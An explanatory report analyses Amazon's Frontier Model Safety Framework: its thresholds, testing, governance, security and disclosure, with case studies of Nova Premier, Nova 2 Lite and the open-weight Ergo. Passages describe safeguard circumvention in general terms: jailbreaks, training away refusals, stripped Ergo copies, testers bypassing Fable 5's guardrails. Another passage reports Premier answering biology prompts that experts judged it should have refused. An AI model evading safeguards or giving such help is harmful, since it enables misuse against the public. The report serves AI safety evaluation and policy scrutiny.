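# Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework of February 2025: origins and design

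## Where the Framework came from and what it covers

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework (the Framework) is the policy by which Amazon decides whether the most capable AI models it builds are safe enough to release. The company published it in February 2025, as five pages of policy and a three-page appendix on security. Its central promise is that Amazon will not deploy a frontier model of its own that exceeds specified risk thresholds unless appropriate safeguards are in place. The thresholds describe three dangerous abilities, which concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

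A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Training a model sets its weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine how it responds to what a user types. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals to help with a crime. Many leading developers therefore keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, while others release "open weights" that anyone may download.

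The Framework is a company safety framework, a type of document that is only a few years old. In such a document, an AI developer writes down ahead of time which abilities in a model would be dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association to which Amazon belongs, traces the idea to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI each published a first version and METR, a nonprofit that specialises in testing AI models, published a primer on the subject. According to the Forum, these documents differ from ordinary risk management because they have to deal with abilities and risks that have not appeared yet. A company writing a rule about AI-designed weapons cannot study past cases the way an airline studies crashes, so it has to guess what the warning signs will look like.

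### From the White House to Paris

Amazon's Framework grew out of voluntary promises to governments, which became more specific over about eighteen months. On 21 July 2023 the White House secured commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It grouped them under the principles of safety, security and trust, according to *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. The companies promised, among other things, to make sure their products were safe before introducing them, but they did not have to define "safe".

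That autumn, ahead of the first AI Safety Summit, the British government pressed harder by asking leading developers to publish their safety policies. Six did so, including Amazon, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. One central question was under what conditions the company would consider it unsafe to continue developing or deploying a model. Amazon's reply, which is in *AI Safety Summit* (2023) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, contains no such conditions. The company answered that measuring model capabilities was still an evolving science, and that the field still needed a shared definition of a "capability", a better account of how capability relates to risk, and ways to provably restrain what a model can do.

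In October 2023, Amazon had not yet said how much added risk would be too much, but it had described a way to measure it. It asked whether a malicious person with Titan, its language models at the time, could do more harm, or do it more easily, than the same person with only internet access. It concluded that Titan added no risk by that measure. The comparison reappears in the Framework, where the thresholds for weapons and for cyberattacks both depend on "uplift", meaning how much better people do a task with the model than with other resources such as internet search.

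Amazon's Framework stems directly from commitments the company made at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government published them on 21 May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), with sixteen signatories including Amazon. According to AGORA's copy of the text (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. Each also agreed to take advice on those thresholds from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate, to explain how it had chosen them, and to give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

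The signatories also agreed to assess whether a model had breached a threshold and to monitor how close it was to doing so. If a model reached a threshold, the company would develop and deploy it further only if it judged that the risk remaining after its precautions would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no precautions could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

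The companies also promised to provide robust security for unreleased model weights and to assign people and resources to the work. They would tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, due in France in February 2025.

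Under the pledge, a company whose system crosses a risk threshold may continue developing it if the company finds precautions that work, and the company itself sets the threshold and judges the precautions. Gladys Rama's *Amazon Joins Microsoft, Google in Putting Limits on Its AI Tech* (AWSInsider, 2024) made the pledge sound tougher by describing the signatories as pledging to "kill" the development of systems that cross a threshold, though it also noted that the commitments carry no legal weight. Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, said the company was proud to endorse the commitments, and agreed that companies should be open about how they manage the risks of frontier models and honour their global commitments.

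Amazon presents the Framework in its opening paragraph as consistent with that endorsement, but its commitment is narrower on one point. The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model in the extreme case, while Amazon promises only not to deploy it. Amazon does write that the Framework will guide its decisions about development as well as launch, but it does not commit anywhere in the document to stop training a model that has become too dangerous. This difference matters in practice because somebody could steal the weights of a finished model even if Amazon never releases it.

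Amazon appears to have met the deadline with days to spare. The exact publication date is uncertain because neither the document nor a separate announcement gives one, but the file name contains the figures 2-7 and 2-9, which probably stand for 7 and 9 February 2025, and the Paris summit opened on 10 February. This timing is consistent with a March report by METR (2025) that linked to the Framework. Later that year, Amazon wrote in *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier's safety* that it had published the Framework "earlier this year", and it has since described its promises as commitments made at the Paris summit.

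METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with frontier safety policies as of December 2025. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that have not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. It also lists IBM, which only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose published framework concerns AI that runs on devices.

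Amazon thanks METR, one of the organisations that first worked out the idea of such frameworks, for feedback during the drafting. Amazon does not disclose what METR recommended or how much of it went into the final version. The acknowledgement does not imply that METR approved of the framework, and METR cautions that including a company's policy in its index is not an endorsement of the substance.

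### Which risks the Framework covers

The Framework covers a small class of dangers, which Amazon defines as severe risks that are unique to frontier models as they grow in size and capability, and that need specialised tests and safeguards. Each threshold describes a model capability that might cause serious harm to the public, mostly through misuse.

Amazon's wider responsible-AI programme, which has eight "dimensions", covers more ordinary failings. The dimensions include safety, fairness, controllability, veracity and robustness, and privacy and security, according to Amazon's account of how it trained its Nova models. Inventing a court ruling is a veracity problem and falls outside the Framework, which does cover a model's ability to coach an amateur through producing a nerve agent. In practice the two programmes use many of the same measures. The Framework's list of current safety measures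 includes the training that teaches a model to meet the eight dimensions and the filters that block harmful requests and answers.

The Framework does not define "frontier model", so it is unclear which models it covers. The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Under a strict reading of that definition, Amazon might have few models to test or none. Amazon uses the term much more loosely. It announced "four new frontier Nova models" in a December 2025 press release and described its newest model as a frontier model a year later. It has also put Nova 2 Lite, which is not the largest Nova model, through the Framework's evaluations. The broader reading is probably right, because Amazon would have trouble arguing that its frontier policy did not apply to a model it sold as "frontier",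 but this reading rests on Amazon's practice rather than the Framework's text.

### The models Amazon builds

Titan's successor was the Nova family, which Amazon launched in December 2024, two months before the Framework. Fortune (2024) reported that the family had six models, for tasks from text processing to video generation, and that Amazon claimed they cost at least 75 percent less than comparable models on its cloud. The most capable, Nova Premier, was to follow in early 2025. A year after the first launch, Amazon (2025) introduced a second generation, along with Nova Act, a service for building agents that operate a web browser, and Nova Forge, which lets other companies build their own variants of Nova by adding their data early in training. Amazon has applied the Framework to models "developed by Amazon", but the text predates Forge and does not make clear whether this includes variants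 that customers have partly trained.

Amazon scaled back its Nova family in 2026. According to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026), Premier was to go out of service on 14 September, and the image model Canvas and the video model Reel on 30 September. Nova 2 Omni reportedly went onto basic maintenance, while Nova 2 Lite, the speech model Nova 2 Sonic, Forge and Act were reportedly to continue. Amazon moved its effort to a new group, Frontier Model Research, under the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel.

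On 1 December 2026 that group released Ergo, a model for software engineering and long autonomous tasks. Amazon (2026) published it with open weights, making it the company's first in-house model that anyone can download. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Many of the safeguards listed in the Framework work only while Amazon itself runs the model, so Amazon seems not to have had a release like Ergo in mind when it wrote the policy.

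### The models Amazon sells for others

Amazon also sells access to models from many other developers through Bedrock, a service run by its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon has acknowledged this double role since its 2023 statement to the British government. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, made under a G7 scheme, it again called itself both a developer and a deployer of AI, and explained that it uses the Frontier Model Safety Framework to define and classify the risks of its Nova models.

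The Framework imposes no requirements on models that Amazon only hosts. Its central promise and duty to test apply to frontier models "developed by Amazon". Amazon has offered Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock since 2023. It added its first OpenAI models, two open-weight ones, in August 2025, GeekWire reported, and has since begun to sell OpenAI's frontier models there too.

The limit matches the Seoul commitments, in which each company made promises about its own models, but it leaves the strongest models on Amazon's cloud outside Amazon's policy. Amazon reports that Ergo scored 65.4 on an in-house software engineering test, compared with 80.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 85.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On a set of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. If any model on Bedrock is close to one of Amazon's thresholds, it is therefore more likely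 to be another company's than Amazon's.

Amazon could have promised to host frontier models only from developers that have a safety framework, but it did not. Anthropic and OpenAI have such frameworks, and Amazon might add little by repeating their tests. But the Bedrock catalogue Amazon described in 2023 also included models from AI21 Labs and Stability AI, neither of which is among the twelve companies on METR's list, though it is possible that neither had a model powerful enough for this to matter.

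Amazon and the developer work out case by case what Amazon does as a host. In April 2026 Amazon offered Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at cyberattack and defence, only to an initial list of approved organisations. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) presents this as a joint decision with Anthropic to be cautious. The aim was for the companies and open-source maintainers on whom much of the internet depends to strengthen their software first.

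In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to suspend both worldwide. The government lifted the controls after 19 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Amazon had tested Fable 5 and told Anthropic that it could get around some of the model's safeguards, and Anthropic responded with a much wider safety margin, according to The Stack's *US lifts block to let Anthropic's Fable model fly*.

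Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer of AWS, explained the company's thinking in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* on the eve of Fable 5's return. Herzog begins with the security of Amazon's cloud, then discusses who should get a model that is good at finding software flaws. Herzog writes that AWS weighs its duties to the internet and society as well as to its customers, and that the most important purpose of the new guardrails is to keep adversaries from using the model for deep vulnerability research. Amazon's testers had helped Anthropic improve the guardrails. When a request triggers them, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

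This is close to the Framework's concern with cyberattacks, but Herzog mentions neither the Framework nor its thresholds. The binding terms come from the developer, Anthropic. AWS (2026) began offering Claude Fable 5.1 that September under Anthropic's "Covered Model" policies, which set extra requirements on data retention, safety review and access wherever a customer obtains the model.

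## How Amazon decides whether a model may be released

Amazon's release process starts from Critical Capability Thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do for the company to treat it as dangerous. The Framework has one threshold for each of its three risk areas. If a model crosses a threshold, senior executives must approve its safeguards and Amazon must test that they work before the public can use the model.

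### The three thresholds

The first threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses it if it can give "expert-level, interactive instruction" that provides material uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools, and if this would enable a non-expert in the subject to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". A model would stay below the threshold if it helped only trained chemists, if it helped amateurs complete most but not all of the steps, or if amateurs using it succeeded only occasionally.

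Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks concerns help given to "a moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. A model meets the threshold only if it gives that person enough material uplift, beyond public research and tools, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities (software flaws an attacker can use) and to automate their development and exploitation. Speeding up an elite hacker's work does not count, and neither does explaining known flaws.

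A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it can replace human researchers by "fully automating" the work of making frontier models that pose a severe risk, from the first research through to deployment. This threshold does not involve uplift. One such risk would be faster progress on enhanced CBRN weapons and methods of cyberattack. The word "fully" makes the threshold very hard to reach. A model that did nine-tenths of a laboratory's research while a few people chose the direction would not reach it, even if the laboratory were moving several times faster than before.

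Researchers can measure uplift in a controlled trial. One group attempts a task with the model and another without it, and the uplift is the difference in their results. Suppose 5 people in 100 succeed with internet search alone and 15 in 100 succeed with the model. The model has tripled the success rate, but most people still fail. The Framework contains no rule for deciding whether that uplift is "material".

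The baseline can also move. Amazon gives internet search as an example of an existing tool, but does not make clear whether other companies' AI models count. If they do, a new Amazon model could give dangerous help without providing any uplift, because people could already get the same help from a free downloadable model. There is a reasonable argument for counting them, since withholding help that is freely available elsewhere protects hardly anyone. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could release a model slightly more dangerous than the last without any single release adding enough uplift to be "material".

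### How Amazon tests a model

Amazon promises to test frontier models during training, before deployment, and before any major update that could meaningfully improve their underlying abilities. It does not say how often it will test during training or what counts as a major update.

The framework lists three kinds of test. Automated benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored by a computer, which makes it easy to compare models. In expert red teaming, specialists inside and outside the company try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. Uplift studies are the controlled trials described above. Amazon expects that it will usually need more than one test to reach a judgement, and aims for tests that correlate as closely as possible with the thresholds. It can't test the thresholds directly, because it would be unethical to have amateurs try to build a nerve agent, for example.

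Amazon first runs a maximal capability evaluation to find the most a model can do in a dangerous area. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon applies Safety Measures, which stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability, and Security Measures, which protect the model's weights and guardrails from unauthorised access. Amazon then runs a safeguards evaluation to test whether these protections adequately reduce the risk. If they do not, Amazon must add more before it deploys the model.

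The order matters because a model may be capable of something dangerous and still refuse to do it. If Amazon tested only the finished product, it could mistake a dangerous model with good safeguards for a harmless one, and would then have no reason to test how strong those safeguards were.

Amazon gives five examples of Safety Measures:

- removing data that could lead to unsafe behaviour from the training set;
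- training the model to behave as intended, using worked examples and human feedback;
- filtering users' requests and the model's answers while it runs;
- making the model resistant to customers who try to train its safeguards away;
- responding quickly to reported incidents, including "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals.

Amazon describes all five as current practice, so it presumably also uses them on models below the thresholds. The Framework does not specify what Amazon would add for a model above a threshold. It comes closest to a standard in a parenthetical example, where safeguards might succeed by "preventing reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". Safeguards could meet that standard even if malicious users occasionally elicited the capability.

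This list is harder to apply to Ergo, the open-weights model that Amazon invites customers to run on their own hardware and customise. Customers' copies retain the effects of data removal and safety training but lack Amazon's filters, and Amazon cannot repair a jailbreak in a copy it does not control. A useful safeguards evaluation of such a model would have to include attempts to retrain it for harmful uses. The Framework promises resistance to malicious retraining by customers but does not describe how Amazon would test it.

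### Who makes the decision

When a model crosses a threshold, the team that ran the tests must report it to Amazon's senior leadership: the Chief Security Officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president in charge of the team that built the model. Senior leadership reviews the plan for reducing the risk, including how Amazon will measure whether it works, and must approve the safeguards before deployment. It also reviews the results of the safeguards evaluation as part of a "go/no-go decision".

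One of the three recipients is therefore the head of the team whose product could be delayed. Including that person makes sense because they can postpone a launch and assign engineers to fix the problem, but they also have the most to lose from a delay. The Chief Security Officer and legal counsel may balance that interest, although the Framework does not give either of them a veto or explain what happens if the three disagree.

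The Framework names no role for Amazon's board, no independent risk officer, no outside body that can block a release, and no whistleblowing channel for employees who think a test result has been ignored. The closest thing to such a channel is the culture of "see something, say something" and "no blame" described in its security appendix. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) adds that a central Responsible AI Governance team coordinates policy review and compliance across the company, and that other responsible-AI teams set requirements for AI developers and assess their progress. Its account of governance does not mention a board role or a whistleblowing channel either. Amazon may have general whistleblowing channels that would cover these concerns, as large companies usually do.

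A less obvious weakness is that senior leadership must receive a report only if a model crosses a threshold. If the testers conclude that a model is just below one, the Framework requires only a review of the results "during launch processes" and does not specify who conducts it. The most important judgement in the process may therefore be one that the testing team makes before any named executive has to be involved. Both of the Nova models whose evaluations Amazon has described in detail were judged to be below the thresholds.

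### The case of Nova 2.0 Lite

Nova 2.0 Lite is a reasoning model that handles text, images and video. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, judged it below all three thresholds. They work in the Amazon Nova Responsible AI group, so the judgment is Amazon's own, though outside organisations contributed to the weapons and AI research assessments.

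The model scored 29 percent on a benchmark about troubleshooting virology experiments, on which expert virologists average 22.1 percent even with internet access. Amazon did not treat this score as crossing the threshold. The threshold's wording supports that decision, since it concerns guiding an amateur to a working weapon, which is very different from answering hard questions.

The more direct evidence came from Nemesys Insights, an outside firm that ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys placed the model below the overall CBRN threshold but found a meaningful uplift in the radiological area, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of attack planning. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and its monitoring of related topics, although the Framework did not require this for a model below the threshold.

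The verdict and the finding are compatible, because better planning falls well short of reliably producing and deploying a weapon. Krishna and colleagues do not give the size of the effect, the participants' expertise or what the comparison group had to work with, so it is hard to tell how far short. The phrase "overall CBRN threshold" is also puzzling, because the Framework refers to "a CBRN weapon", which includes a radiological weapon. A model that enabled amateurs to build only radiological weapons would cross the threshold even if it were harmless in the other three areas.

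Krishna and colleagues also write that the results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons confirm that Amazon's existing safety systems work. If those systems were running during the study and lowered the results, the model's full capabilities remain unknown. They do not report a second study with the stronger radiological filters in place.

In the cyber tests, Amazon used Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles in which the model has to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string of text. Without guidance, Nova 2.0 Lite solved 10 percent (about four puzzles), compared with 2.5 percent (about one) for each of two earlier models, Nova Pro and Nova Premier. Most of that improvement was on easy puzzles. With guidance, Nova 2.0 Lite scored 15 percent and the earlier models scored 7.5 percent. Testers then tried the model in realistic practice networks, first on its own, then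 with extra context, and finally as an assistant to a person. The only improvement they saw was a marginal one in cloud security.

Krishna and colleagues at one point describe the cyber threshold as enabling a "non-expert" to find and exploit valuable flaws, whereas the Framework refers to a moderately skilled actor. Their paraphrase makes the threshold harder to reach, because a model could be very useful to someone with a relevant degree but useless to a beginner. Their conclusion returns to the Framework's wording, which suggests the change was a slip.

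Amazon tested Nova 2.0 Lite's ability to do AI research with RE-Bench, a set of open-ended engineering tasks like those people do when building models. Nova 2.0 Lite wrote competent code and made sensible plans, but often failed to finish the tasks. Asked to repair a damaged model, it copied in parts of the wrong size and did not work out why they failed to fit. On another task, it tried one design after another but overlooked the need to train the result. It did, however, speed up a training script by trial and error.

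METR, the testing nonprofit that had commented on a draft of the Framework, agreed that the model did not cross the AI research threshold. It relied mainly on transcripts and benchmark scores that Amazon supplied, along with information that helped it rule out that Amazon had badly underestimated the model. METR's review is a useful check on Amazon's reading of its own results, but METR did not describe running any tests itself. Krishna and colleagues write that external reviewers agree the model is safe for public release, which is a broader claim than METR's published statement about a single threshold. They do not name an outside reviewer for the cyber results.

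Amazon said in its questionnaire answers for Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* that it contracts and pays its external evaluators, and it listed METR among them. Payment is normal for this kind of work and does not make the findings wrong, but Stanford withheld a point because Amazon had not disclosed the terms, such as whether an evaluator may publish results that Amazon dislikes. Amazon also said that it does not coordinate evaluations with any government body.

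### How the Nova Premier tests differed

The evidence on weapons was more limited when Amazon evaluated Nova Premier in 2025. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an exploratory check by Nemesys. Nemesys gave the model 120 biology prompts, and three experts scored each answer. Premier answered 78 prompts directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. Its direct answers were highly accurate but only moderately complete. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats.

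That check had no comparison group, so it could not measure the uplift that the threshold is about. Krishna and colleagues promised more rigorous studies for later models, and the study of nearly 800 people was a large step in that direction.

The Premier evaluation also shows how easily the two stages of testing can overlap. Amazon's filters stopped the model partway through at least one of the security puzzles, and its cybersecurity teams cited the guardrails in judging the model safe. METR noticed that filters were also active during simulated research scenarios and recommended repeating some of the tests with them off. Krishna and colleagues do not explain how they separated what Premier could not do from what the filters prevented, which is the distinction a maximal capability evaluation is meant to make.

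In those simulations, groups of AI agents pursued a research goal while other models scored their conduct for safety. The scoring models flagged 32.2 percent of the agents running on Premier and 17.4 percent of those running on the older Nova Pro, but Amazon's reviewers decided that none of the behaviour crossed a threshold. The later evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite mentions multi-agent stress tests in its introduction but reports no results from them.

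### Flexible wording and its costs

Amazon set no numerical thresholds for "material uplift" or "appropriate" safeguards, and there is a good case for that choice. Benchmarks go out of date quickly, and a company that must stay under a fixed score has a reason to train its model to do badly on that test. A threshold can also turn out to be wrong. For example, a rule against releasing any model that outscored expert virologists would have blocked both Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite, though neither seems close to being able to guide an amateur through a weapons programme.

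Amazon could keep the thresholds in words and still announce, before each study, what result would count as material. Otherwise, a company can see an awkward result and then decide that it was too small to matter. Nothing suggests that Amazon did this with the radiological finding, but outsiders cannot rule it out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, criticises even the fuller frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

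Amazon promises to halt deployment but not development, which leaves a more serious gap and is narrower than the Seoul commitments. But stopping all development at a threshold could be self-defeating, because teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests requires further training. The Framework also requires Security Measures as soon as Amazon determines that a model has reached a threshold, even if no launch is near. This partly addresses the risk that someone could steal a dangerous model before its release.

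Amazon's promise not to deploy a dangerous model offers much less protection against the risks of automated AI research than against weapons and cyber risks. The weapons and cyber thresholds mainly concern what outsiders might do with a model, so keeping the model from the public removes most of the danger. An AI system that could replace a laboratory's researchers would be most useful to a company with many chips and its own models to improve, such as Amazon. Amazon could withhold the system from every customer, use it to build a more dangerous successor, and still keep its promise not to deploy.

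The Framework does not clearly cover such internal use. In some places Amazon promises not to "deploy" a model and in others not to deploy or release it "publicly", and it never states whether giving a model to its own staff counts. Companies need to try out a model to learn how it behaves, and it is sensible to start with a small group of known users, but early access can extend beyond the company. Amazon told Stanford CRFM that internal and external customers used Nova Premier in a private beta for four to five weeks before its general release, and that it ran evaluations between the beta and the release. It did not say whether these included the Framework's tests. If they did, some customers had the model before Amazon knew whether it had crossed a threshold.

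When METR assessed Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon gave it information that put an upper limit on the time between the model's first internal use and its public deployment. METR cited this as one reason for its greater confidence in the result. Krishna and colleagues do not publish the figure.

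## What Amazon promises on security and disclosure

Filters and refusal training protect the public only while Amazon controls the model, so the Framework requires Security Measures as well as Safety Measures. Amazon intends the Security Measures to keep unauthorised people away from the model's weights and guardrails.

Someone who stole the weights could run the model without Amazon's filters and train away its refusals, which takes far less computing power than building a model. An intruder who gained permission to change the guardrails would not need the weights, because they could switch off the filter on questions about nerve agents and then ask the model those questions through Amazon's own service. Even a stolen copy of a filter would help an attacker, who could try thousands of wordings in private until one got through.

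### The controls already in place

Most of Appendix A, the three pages on security at the end of the Framework, describes protections that Amazon built for the whole company and its cloud customers, and that also apply to Amazon's own models.

Amazon trains and runs its models on servers that use Nitro, hardware that it designed. On an ordinary cloud server, software called a hypervisor divides the machine among customers, and its administrators may be able to read what the customers are running. Nitro moves almost all of the hypervisor's work onto separate components that, according to Amazon, no one can access. Amazon cites a review of its claims by the security firm NCC Group. The servers run in isolated private networks, and Amazon logs the traffic.

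Amazon encrypts the model's data and its checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. It keeps the keys in a separate service, so a thief couldn't read a stolen disk without also getting the keys. Encryption offers less protection against employees, because some of them need to run the model, and a machine has to decrypt the weights to run it.

Engineers and data scientists must belong to the right "Critical Permission Group" to work on a model or its data, and must log in with a physical security token from a computer that Amazon manages. Some sensitive operations and every change to the company's code require two people. The staff who build and operate the data centres have no access to the software running there.

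To guard against insiders misusing their legitimate access, Amazon also runs background checks where local law allows and watches for unusual patterns in how employees use sensitive material. Its examples of such material are code repositories, wiki pages and design documents. The list omits model weights, though they would be an obvious thing to watch.

The framework is unclear on two points. Amazon also encrypts the "local, temporary copies" of model data that staff use for experiments, but each is another copy that could be stolen, and Amazon does not specify whether one can include a complete set of weights. According to the appendix, all frontier development happens in AWS accounts that meet the company's security standard, but the main text applies the standard only to development "that occurs in AWS accounts", which allows for work done elsewhere.

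### The stronger controls still to come

A model that could help an amateur make a nerve agent would attract more capable thieves than an ordinary chatbot does, possibly including foreign intelligence services. Amazon calls its current controls a baseline for "more advanced security approaches", which it is designing for models at or beyond the thresholds. It says it will deploy these approaches in the "timeframes expected" for such models, but it does not describe them, name a security standard they will meet, or set a date.

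The timing of the stronger controls matters because a model's weights exist before anyone knows how dangerous the model is. If a test during training shows that a half-finished model has crossed a threshold, its checkpoints are already on Amazon's servers under baseline security, and the stronger controls would have to be ready that day. Amazon could have promised to put those controls in place before training any model it expected to reach a threshold, but it did not.

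A company has good reason to keep the details of its defences private, since attackers would read them too. But it could name the kind of attacker it means to stop, such as a criminal gang or a state, without revealing how. Amazon is more specific about its near-term work. Its threat teams are building ways to track advanced attackers who target AI models, it pays outside researchers who find flaws, and it plans to share signs of attack with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

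Other developers have published little about how they protect weights. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on the promises that Amazon and others began making in 2023. The average score was 52 percent overall but only 17 percent for the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The scores depend on what companies disclose, so a zero may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than poor security. By comparison, Amazon's three pages on security are a substantial disclosure, although most of their content would apply equally to other data on AWS, such as a bank's.

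People can copy a model's abilities through its answers even if its weights are secret. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Amazon sold this as a feature of Nova Premier, which customers could use to train their own variants of the smaller Nova models. An outsider could attempt distillation without permission by collecting enough answers. The Framework does not discuss this possibility, but filters on harmful answers would limit what an outsider could copy.

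### Ergo and the problem of open weights

With Ergo, its downloadable model, Amazon gave up secrecy altogether. Nobody needs to steal weights that the company gives away.

Amazon has tried to fill the gap with a licence. Users may modify, share and sell Ergo, but they may not deliberately get around its safeguards, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). A day after the release, the German site reported that versions with the safeguards circumvented were already circulating on Hugging Face, where Amazon had published the weights. Anyone who uses one of these versions breaches the licence. But Amazon can enforce the licence only against people it can identify, and the licence is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack.

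Ergo's size offers slightly more protection. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight current data-centre chips, depending on the type. Few people own that much hardware, but a criminal group with money could rent it.

The safety of an open release therefore depends mostly on the maximal capability evaluation. If Ergo is far below every threshold, removing its safeguards would not create the risks that the Framework is meant to prevent. But Amazon cannot recall the copies if it has misjudged the model. Amazon would also need a wider margin below the thresholds than for a closed model, because other people can train Ergo further. The Framework requires new tests before major updates to a deployed model, but Amazon has no way to test the versions other people make privately.

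Amazon has publicly supported testing of this kind. Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) reports that the company called for "rigorous testing" and safeguards about ten weeks before Ergo came out. It is unclear whether Amazon put Ergo through the Framework's tests. KIberblick's article cites the announcement, the licence and two model cards, and reports no such evaluation. This is only weak evidence that none took place, because the article is a guide for prospective users and may have left the subject out. It does report that Amazon has not tested Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, but the Framework does not cover the risks of those uses.

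On the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Ergo scored 38 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, so a defender of the release could argue that attackers already had better models to download. This argument is weaker for cyberattacks than for weapons, because Ergo specialises in software. In Amazon's own coding tests, it came first or second among the open models Amazon chose for comparison. Skill at writing software overlaps with skill at breaking it, so outsiders would most need to see Ergo's cyber results.

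### What Amazon publishes when it launches a model

Amazon promises to publish "information about the frontier model evaluation for safety and security" in connection with each frontier launch. The information would appear in model documentation such as service cards, which publicly describe a model's uses, limits and tests. Amazon does not promise to publish scores, methods or the opinions of outside testers. "In connection with" also sets no deadline, so a short statement on launch day would probably satisfy the promise.

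Amazon has published much more than that, but only after customers had begun using the models. Nova Premier launched on 30 April 2025, and Amazon published the full report on its risks in July. Nova 2 Lite launched on 2 December 2025, and its full report came out eight weeks later, on 27 January 2026.

Amazon published a technical report with the launch of Nova 2 that covers each of the Framework's three risk areas in a paragraph. The report lists the benchmarks, names Nemesys Insights and METR as outside assessors, and concludes that Nova 2 is below the threshold in each area. It gives no scores for any of these tests, although it gives many for mathematics, coding, speech and image editing, alongside those of competing models.

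The brief launch document does not mention the radiological uplift that Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) reported in January. In it, Amazon states that releasing Nova 2 "does not pose an elevated security risk", but also notes that its assessments were continuing. If Amazon did not yet have the uplift result, it released the model before finishing its most direct test of the weapons threshold, which fits badly with its promise to evaluate models before deployment. If it already had the result, it left the most important finding out of its first public account.

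The coverage of the four Nova 2 models was also uneven. Amazon tested Lite, Pro and Omni under the Framework, and tested Lite and Pro in more detail. It does not list Sonic, the speech model, among the tested models, even though it had announced all four as frontier models. Leaving Sonic out may have been sensible, since people are unlikely to get weapons advice from a model for spoken customer service. But Amazon could have explained the choice, which would have required it to define "frontier".

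Pro is a more important case because it is the most capable of the four. It solved 61.5 percent of the problems on a standard software engineering benchmark, compared with 53.6 percent for Lite. But the detailed January report covers Lite, which Amazon had made generally available, so outsiders got a fuller account of the weaker model. This fits the Framework's logic, in which public release triggers most of the duties.

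Amazon submitted its 2025 report to the OECD, the international body that collects companies' answers under the G7 scheme. The report describes Amazon's mix of benchmarks, expert testing and human assessment in nearly the same words as the Framework, then refers readers to the Framework. It confirms that Amazon stands by this method but contains no separate evidence that Amazon follows it.

Amazon answered the questions about its paid evaluators for Stanford's transparency index of December 2025, which suggests that the whole industry has become less open. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power used for training, and what happened after release.

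### The yearly review

Amazon calls the Framework a "living document" and promises to revisit it at least once a year and after significant technological developments. The first review was therefore due by February 2026. Amazon still cited the February 2025 text when it launched Nova 2 in December 2025.

Amazon promises to revisit the document and update it "as necessary", but not to announce its reviews. Readers of an unchanged text therefore cannot tell whether Amazon reviewed it and found nothing to fix or did not review it at all. Publishing a dated note after each review would tell them, and would take very little effort.

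By Amazon's own standard, the release of Ergo looks like a good time to update the Framework, since many of the safeguards it lists do not work on a model that people run themselves.

### When the promises become law

In its December 2025 survey of company frameworks, METR added references to new rules from California and the EU, both of which can turn parts of a voluntary policy into legal duties.

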